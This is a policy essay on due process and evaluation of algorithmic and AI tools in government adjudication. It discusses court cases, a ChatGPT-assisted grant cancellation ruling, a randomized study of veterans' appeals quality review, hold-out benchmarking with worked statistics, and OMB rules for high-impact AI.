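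In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a sentencing judge use a risk score whose workings were a trade secret. Coglianese and Lai (2022) stress in *Assessing Automated Administration* that the score was not the "determinative factor" in the sentence. This suggests that courts are more comfortable with a tool that advises a decision-maker than with one that makes the decision itself.

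That distinction is only as good as the human review behind it. Engstrom, Haim and Ho warn that some adjudicators may defer to a tool even when it is wrong, or attend only to the errors it flags. Others may ignore it. In an inspector general's survey about Insight, Social Security's program for checking draft decisions, 20% of adjudicators said its error flags were inaccurate. Perhaps more worrying, 35% said they had no way to submit feedback when the program needed improvement.

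### Due process when an error repeats

In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) argues that the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* is poorly suited to automated systems. Working out a computer system's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up as the agency corrects wrong decisions.

Engstrom, Haim and Ho adopt Citron's point that an audit can be worth its cost across many claimants even when it isn't in a single claimant's case. Suppose an audit of a benefits model would cost $2 million, and a hidden error costs each affected claimant $10,000. The audit would cost far more than one claimant's loss, but if the error affects 5,000 claimants, their losses total $50 million.

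The doctrine may be more flexible than this criticism implies. In *Mathews*, the Court said that the risk of error across the generality of cases should shape procedure, so a judge could count the other 4,999 claimants. In practice, though, the judge would need to know about them, and is unlikely to learn about them from one claimant's file.

Citron argues that programmers inevitably change rules when they turn them into code, in ways that the public and the courts cannot review, and that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right. She proposes new safeguards, including an "inquisitorial" system of quality control that would actively look for errors instead of relying on each claimant to prove one.

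Coglianese and Lai are much less troubled, and conclude that current doctrine poses no intrinsic obstacle to government AI, even when a system makes the final decision. If it reduces errors and costs less, they think it would pass the *Mathews* test quite easily, and that due process might eventually require agencies to use it. They point out that human judgment is opaque too, and that courts do not demand a complete account of it. They expect an agency to satisfy a court by explaining in general terms how it designed the algorithm and what data the algorithm uses. But they accept that an agency could lose in court if it builds a system carelessly, and they recommend testing and public engagement when the stakes are high.

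These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Coglianese and Lai are mainly asking what the law forbids, and Citron what it ought to require. But Coglianese and Lai's comparison with human judgment leaves out that a faulty model can affect every claimant in the country, while a biased examiner affects only her own caseload. Their favorable reading of *Mathews* also assumes there is evidence that errors fell. Engstrom's benchmarking proposal, in which agencies would decide a random set of cases without the tool for comparison, would supply that evidence.

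A claimant given only a general description of the algorithm would also not know why she lost. Lawmakers can require a more specific explanation. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman note that federal credit law makes lenders state the specific principal reasons for turning someone down. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that lenders could not use an algorithm if it was too opaque for them to give those reasons.

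### An oversight board

Courts hear one dispute at a time, and public comment usually concerns one version of a tool. Engstrom therefore suggests an AI oversight board, either inside each agency or as a separate body covering all of them. Technologists, lawyers and agency representatives would monitor the tools, investigate problems and recommend changes. He does not say whether agencies would have to follow the recommendations. If they did not, a board might have little effect on an agency that wanted to keep a faulty tool.

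In his later article, Haim emphasizes internal controls even more. He argues that courts and legislatures lack the capacity and insight to supervise algorithms well, and that agencies' own rules, testing and skilled staff can do more. He supports this partly with evidence on human decisions, including *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, which Handan-Nader co-wrote. However, an agency may not want to find its own mistakes. Haim acknowledges misaligned incentives and keeps a role for outside law, through disclosure requirements and lawsuits that seek structural reform.

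Agencies now have Chief AI Officers and a council that coordinates them, but this is quite different from Engstrom's board. According to Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman, the Trump administration wants the officers to focus on removing barriers to AI use. Its memos call for human review and a chance to appeal where possible, but do not appear to require agencies to tell the people affected that they used AI, and people who don't know this are unlikely to appeal.

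### The 2026 ruling on ChatGPT and humanities grants

A recent case gives some evidence on these expectations. In April 2025 the government canceled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) found that two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, had controlled the selection of grants to cancel.

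One of the DOGE employees, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that the endowment's staff had not linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", without defining DEI, and requested an answer of under 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes and for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. The endowment's acting chairman, who did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, objected to canceling grants for unconvincing reasons, but the DOGE employees overruled him.

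McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the equal protection guarantee, and that DOGE had no statutory authority to make them. She described ChatGPT as "the Government's chosen instrument" and said its use did not excuse unconstitutional conduct, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*. She did not decide the case under the APA. The plaintiffs no longer sought relief under it, and she doubted that it offered a reliable route, partly because DOGE might not count as an "agency". The ruling therefore only partly matched Engstrom's expectation that statutes would matter most.

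The APA had still mattered earlier in the case, because it requires review on the "whole record". The government first produced 27 documents, none of which showed any use of AI. After McMahon ordered it to complete the record and allowed discovery, it produced about 3,700 more, and ChatGPT's role became known. The termination letter she reproduces in her opinion does not mention ChatGPT.

She also didn't need to know how ChatGPT works, because the prompt and the one-line rationales were in plain English and many of the rationales were clearly bad. Engstrom's concern about judges who lack technical training therefore remains untested. In *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, Ascher concludes that a language model may be unsuitable for a task if the agency can't practicably check its output. Here an official did question the output, but he had no power to stop the cancellations. This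 was one trial court's ruling on an extreme case, so it is weak evidence of how judges would treat a carefully tested model for disability claims.

The law on deference has also changed. Coglianese and Lai expected judges to defer to agencies on machine learning, as they do on other complex technical matters. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the separate practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but left in place deferential review of facts and policy. A year later, in the environmental review case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, it told judges to give agencies substantial deference on technical choices. An agency may now find it easier to defend how it built a model than to defend its legal authority to delegate decisions to the model.

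## Randomized evidence: checking the accuracy of decisions over time

A court that defers to an agency's technical judgment is trusting the agency to find its own mistakes. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, tests how well the Board of Veterans' Appeals did this between 2003 and 2016. People made all the decisions in the study, and it did not test any AI tool. It is relevant to agency AI because of its method and its findings on how an agency reviewed its own work.

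### Random selection at the Board

The Board hears appeals from veterans whose claims, mostly for disability compensation, the Department of Veterans Affairs has denied. A veteran who loses there can appeal to a federal court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which may remand the case (send it back for the Board to decide again). Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019) put the average wait to resolve a disputed claim at seven years, so avoidable remands harm veterans.

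In 1998 the Board set up a quality review program to measure its accuracy and reduce remands. It picked 5% to 10% of draft decisions at random and gave them to a team of full-time staff attorneys. An attorney who found a legal error wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

Random selection makes this a natural experiment. If the Board had sent its hardest cases for review, those cases might have come back from court more often than the others even if the review had helped. Because the draw was random, the two groups should be alike on average in difficulty, in which judge wrote the draft, and in factors nobody recorded. Any later difference between them must then come from the review or from chance.

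Ho and colleagues compared the groups using the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases. They found no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court remanded. Their February 2019 working paper also reports no appreciable effect on reversals.

They describe their estimates as precise, and a rough calculation shows why having so many cases helps. Suppose the attorneys read 30,000 of the 600,000 drafts, and the court sent back 5% of the Board's decisions. Chance alone would then rarely move the gap between the groups by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

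The comparison alone cannot rule out that judges wrote every draft more carefully because any draft might be picked, since both groups would then have improved together. But the program mainly relied on correcting the drafts it picked, and those corrections had no visible effect.

### Why the reviews changed so little

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the program was probably ineffective by design. The Board reported its "accuracy rate", which was between 91% and 95% for over a decade, to Congress and the public. Every error the attorneys recorded would have lowered that rate. According to Stanford News, the researchers found that the Board counted errors in an extremely deferential way.

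Lenient reviewing also limits how much good a review can do. If the attorneys objected to about 6% of the drafts, the other 94% went out unchanged. Even if every memo had completely fixed its draft, the effect across all reviewed cases would have been small. The study is therefore strong evidence against this program, but much weaker evidence against careful second readings in general.

When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court still remanded nearly three-quarters of them. The share of all the Board's decisions that were wrong could be lower, because people tend to appeal the decisions that look weakest. Suppose the attorneys passed 1,000 decisions, veterans appealed 80 of them, and the court remanded 60. The known failure rate would be 6%, and nothing would be known about the 920 decisions that nobody appealed. The high remand rate does show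 that the Board's attorneys and the court were applying very different standards.

David Ames, a co-author, had been chief of the office that ran the reviews. He later said that talented attorneys had spent their time producing "an essentially arbitrary number". Ames was an insider with a strong opinion, but others also raised concerns. The department's general counsel questioned the accuracy rate in 2010, and in 2017 about 100 staff attorneys told congressional committees that they had lost confidence in the Board's management.

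The reported accuracy rate stayed high even when the Board worked faster. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR comment piece by the researchers, notes that the Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, and reported 94% accuracy for 2018. An agency could decide 62% more cases in a year without making more mistakes, but it would need better evidence than this to show it.

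In November 2023 GAO, the audit office of Congress, told lawmakers that the Board was still checking a random sample of drafts each month for types of error that the Board itself defined. The Board also tracked what the court did with its decisions, but it had not fully assessed why common errors kept happening. GAO cited the 2019 study in its testimony.

### What hearings were supposed to achieve

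In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients were entitled to a hearing, with many of the protections of a trial, before the government cut off their benefits. According to *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, the premise was that agencies would decide more accurately if they gave people the procedural rights they would have in court.

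Federal agencies now decide more cases than all the federal courts combined, and Ames and colleagues argue that the agencies have struggled to decide them accurately enough. They interviewed senior officials and studied internal documents at three agencies, and found years of uneven progress as managers tried to balance speed against quality. The agencies were often unclear about the purpose of their quality programs.

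Many scholars had hoped that better internal management would succeed where hearings had not. The veterans data, which the article also uses, provided the first rigorous test of that hope. Ames and colleagues conclude that the Board used its program to placate Congress, and that neither courts nor managers can fix mass adjudication alone. They propose combining outside intervention, oversight by stakeholders, and internal management. Their specific proposals draw on a pilot that Ames designed at the Board. That pilot deserves the same kind of independent test that they gave the original program.

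In a later article, *The New Due Process*, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) write about state courts, where a bank or landlord with a lawyer typically faces a person without one. They want judges to ask more questions and courts to monitor their own error rates. But they insist on keeping hearings, because even an excellent quality program cannot give people the dignity of being heard. For example, a structured form may draw out the legally relevant facts while leaving a tenant less room to tell her own story.

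Marcus and colleagues are still optimistic about software for some tasks. The Los Angeles County Superior Court handles about 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, in which the person sued usually never responds. California law lists the documents the creditor must file. Staff attorneys have only a few minutes to check each request, and they miss some errors. A prototype AI tool was highly accurate at the same check, and the court began deploying it on live cases in summer 2026. If the tool performs as well as the early results suggest, Marcus and colleagues think due process should require such checks, at least where state law already tells judges to examine the evidence.

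This task suits AI unusually well because the law specifies what a complete file contains. It is much harder to judge whether a veteran's back injury prevents him from working, and two careful reviewers may disagree. Marcus also worked on both veterans papers and Engstrom led the 2020 report, so the article is better read as a development of their thinking than as independent support for it.

### From judges to software

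Some of the reasoning that Engstrom and colleagues borrow from the veterans study applies well to software. An agency that has paid for an AI tool has a motive to report that it works, just as the Board had a motive to report that its decisions were accurate. If the agency also chooses what counts as an error, it can produce a high score without improving anything.

Quality review might work better on software than it did at the Board, provided somebody acts on the results. Correcting a judge's mistake may help only one veteran, but an error that a program repeats is easier to find in a sample, and the agency can fix it everywhere at once. An agency can also rerun a program on thousands of old files, which it could never ask a judge to do.

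The study also counts against the 2020 report's suggestion that in-house experts can be a powerful source of accountability. Engstrom and colleagues reason that good engineering and professional ethics lead these experts to build tools that others can audit. The Board's reviewers were skilled in-house staff who knew the law, and the program still failed. In-house capacity may be necessary for a good evaluation, but it doesn't protect evaluators from managers who want favorable numbers.

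### Benchmarking with a random hold-out

The 2020 report's more promising idea is to benchmark AI-assisted decisions against a random set of cases decided without the tool. Social Security could switch off Insight for randomly chosen claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission could have investigators handle some cases without seeing the risk scores. Engstrom and colleagues expect this to expose bias in a tool, as well as staff who defer to it too readily. The held-out cases would also supply new training data that the tool had not influenced, and let the agency check products it had bought.

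Without random assignment, it is hard to separate a tool's effects from differences in who uses it and on which cases. Social Security tried a tool that grouped similar appeals so that an adjudicator could work through them in order. The agency reported that processing time fell by 12% and that returns of cases to staff attorneys fell by 7.5%. But the adjudicators who used the tool had volunteered, and they may have been more motivated, faster and more careful to begin with. When the 2020 report came out, hearing-level staff had to use another tool, Insight, for fully favorable decisions but could skip it for unfavorable ones, so comparing decisions made with and without it would largely mean comparing grants with denials.

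The inspector general's survey of Insight users doesn't show whether the tool reduces mistakes either. In the survey, 20% of users called its flags inaccurate, 35% had no way to send feedback, and only 30% thought the program improved processing time. These are opinions, and an adjudicator who finds the flags annoying can still make fewer mistakes because of them. The inspector general recommended that the agency develop measures of whether Insight was achieving its goals.

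An invented example shows what such a measure would involve. Suppose reviewers find errors in 12% of decisions made without a tool and 9% of decisions made with it. The reduction is 3 percentage points, but a different random draw would have given a somewhat different answer. With 500 cases in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures this sampling noise, is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 500 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 500) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points.

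The estimated difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true difference.

| Cases in each group | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | 95% interval for the reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 60 | 45 | −0.8 to 6.8 points |
| 2,000 | 240 | 180 | 1.1 to 4.9 points |

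With 500 cases in each group, the agency can't rule out that the tool has no effect or even does slight harm. With 2,000 in each group, it can be fairly confident that the tool helps, but not about how much. It would need roughly 1,600 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 3 points.

### Cost, fairness and the meaning of an error

Most of the cost is staff time for reviewing cases. If a careful review takes three hours, 4,000 cases would take 12,000 hours, or between six and seven people working for a year. That is a lot for one office with a backlog, but modest for a national program that makes hundreds of thousands of decisions. The agency could run one trial of this size, then maintain a small hold-out to detect whether the tool gets worse as claims or the software change.

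A harder objection is that holding some people's cases out is unfair to them. If the tool works as well as in the example, the 2,000 people held out would receive 60 more wrong decisions than they would have with it. Before the trial, however, nobody knows whether the tool helps or harms. The agency can also protect people in both groups by reviewing draft decisions before it issues them, recording each error and then correcting it, as the Board's program already did. The held-out claimants would then be better protected than most, though their decisions would take somewhat longer.

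How reviewers define an error can decide the result. If they are lenient and catch only half of the mistakes in each group, they would report error rates of 6% and 4.5%. Even with 2,000 cases per group, the confidence interval for the difference would run from 0.1 to 2.9 points. A useful tool would look barely useful, and the agency's error rate would appear to be half of what it was. The bias can also favor the tool, which is almost guaranteed to look good if reviewers work from the same checklist that the developers used to write its flags.

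A decision may be wrong even if the judge applied the law correctly to the file. Under a view that Marcus and colleagues take from the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, a benefits agency errs if it turns down someone who is disabled, even if she presented her evidence badly. Veterans can file a supplemental claim after a denial, and CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* counts 685,669 of these in the 2025 fiscal year, of which roughly half won at least partial relief. According to the firm, much of the correction happens later because attorneys generally cannot help until after the first decision. Many of those first denials may have been legally sound but wrong about the veteran, and a hold-out trial that scored only legal reasoning would miss those errors.

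For these reasons, the people who define and count the errors should not answer to the managers who report the accuracy rate. An inspector general or a university team could do this work and publish their definition of an error before the trial begins, so that nobody can adjust it afterward.

### Evaluating a policy while it spreads

Sometimes an agency cannot hold cases out indefinitely, because the law or public pressure requires it to extend a policy to everyone. It can then use the stepped-wedge design of Handan-Nader's King County trial, in which every group eventually gets the policy, but in random order. A benefits agency with twelve offices could introduce a tool in three of them each quarter, in random order, and compare them with the offices still waiting. The King County study combined this design with synthetic control methods, which give more weight to comparison groups whose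 past record resembles that of the group under study. This helps when there are too few groups for random order alone to balance them. But the comparison ends when the last group joins, so the design cannot show whether a tool still works three years later.

Her 2024 work on word embeddings applies the same caution to language software. The numbers in an embedding are estimated from a particular body of text, and a different sample would give different numbers. The estimates are less certain for rare words. A researcher who finds that two words seem closely related therefore needs to measure the uncertainty before drawing a conclusion, as the agency with 500 cases did. The method does not show whether a decision about a person is correct.

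### Evaluation as a legal duty

In *Evaluation as Due Process*, a related article that Handan-Nader did not co-write, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) go further and treat evaluation as a constitutional requirement. They start from the risk of error that courts weigh under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, and reason that an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it cannot know that risk and so is likely to violate due process. They think it is also likely to be acting arbitrarily under administrative law.

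Their examples come mainly from state benefits. Michigan's automated system accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud and was wrong about 93% of them. But human decisions can be poor too. In 2023, nearly half of denials of food assistance were improper or lacked adequate notice. An agency that measured only its software's mistakes could reject a tool that was better than its current practice. Ho and colleagues audited the chatbots that states use to advise people about claims, and found vulnerabilities in systems that had received little scrutiny. They point to the Internal Revenue Service, which has long evaluated its telephone help lines, as proof that a large agency with limited resources can do this kind of evaluation.

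The constitutional argument is plausible but ambitious. The authors write that unevaluated AI "likely" violates due process, and they also look to legislation, agency guidance and purchasing contracts to require evaluation. The requirement would not be the same for every tool. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues object to rules that demand a fixed set of safeguards for every agency use of AI, and argue that the process should fit the risk. A program that sorts mail needs much less testing than one that recommends denying a claim. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) add that evaluation has to continue after launch, because one-off tests reveal little about how a system performs in real use. Some of this work has started. Magesh, Martin and colleagues describe a project with the US and Colorado labor departments to build and evaluate generative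 AI tools for a benefits program.

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), already gives federal agencies some duties of this kind. It set an April 2026 deadline for agencies to document basic safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. Tools for deciding claims to critical benefits are presumed to be high-impact when their output plays that role. An agency must stop using a high-impact tool that does not comply unless its Chief AI Officer grants a waiver. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, and the agency must generally publish a summary of it.

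Before launching such a tool, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. It must also write an impact assessment that compares the tool's expected benefits with the agency's existing process, and someone who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment. After launch, the agency must monitor the tool for harmful effects and for changes in the system or its data. It must also train the tool's operators and, where appropriate, give users and the public a way to send feedback, which many Insight users lacked.

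These rules don't require a random hold-out. An agency may support its claim of expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a well-written description could be enough. The independent reviewer works for the same agency, as the Board's attorneys did. The rules might not cover a tool like Insight at all, since it flags possible problems in a draft that a person has written, and its output may not count as a principal basis for the decision.

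OMB also exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer approves them, though agencies should still follow the practices where they can. People should be able to opt out of a pilot when possible. An agency can still run a randomized trial by drawing both groups from people who agree to take part, although the results may not hold for those who refuse. The pilot is also the easiest time to run the trial, because most of the agency's staff are still deciding cases without the tool.
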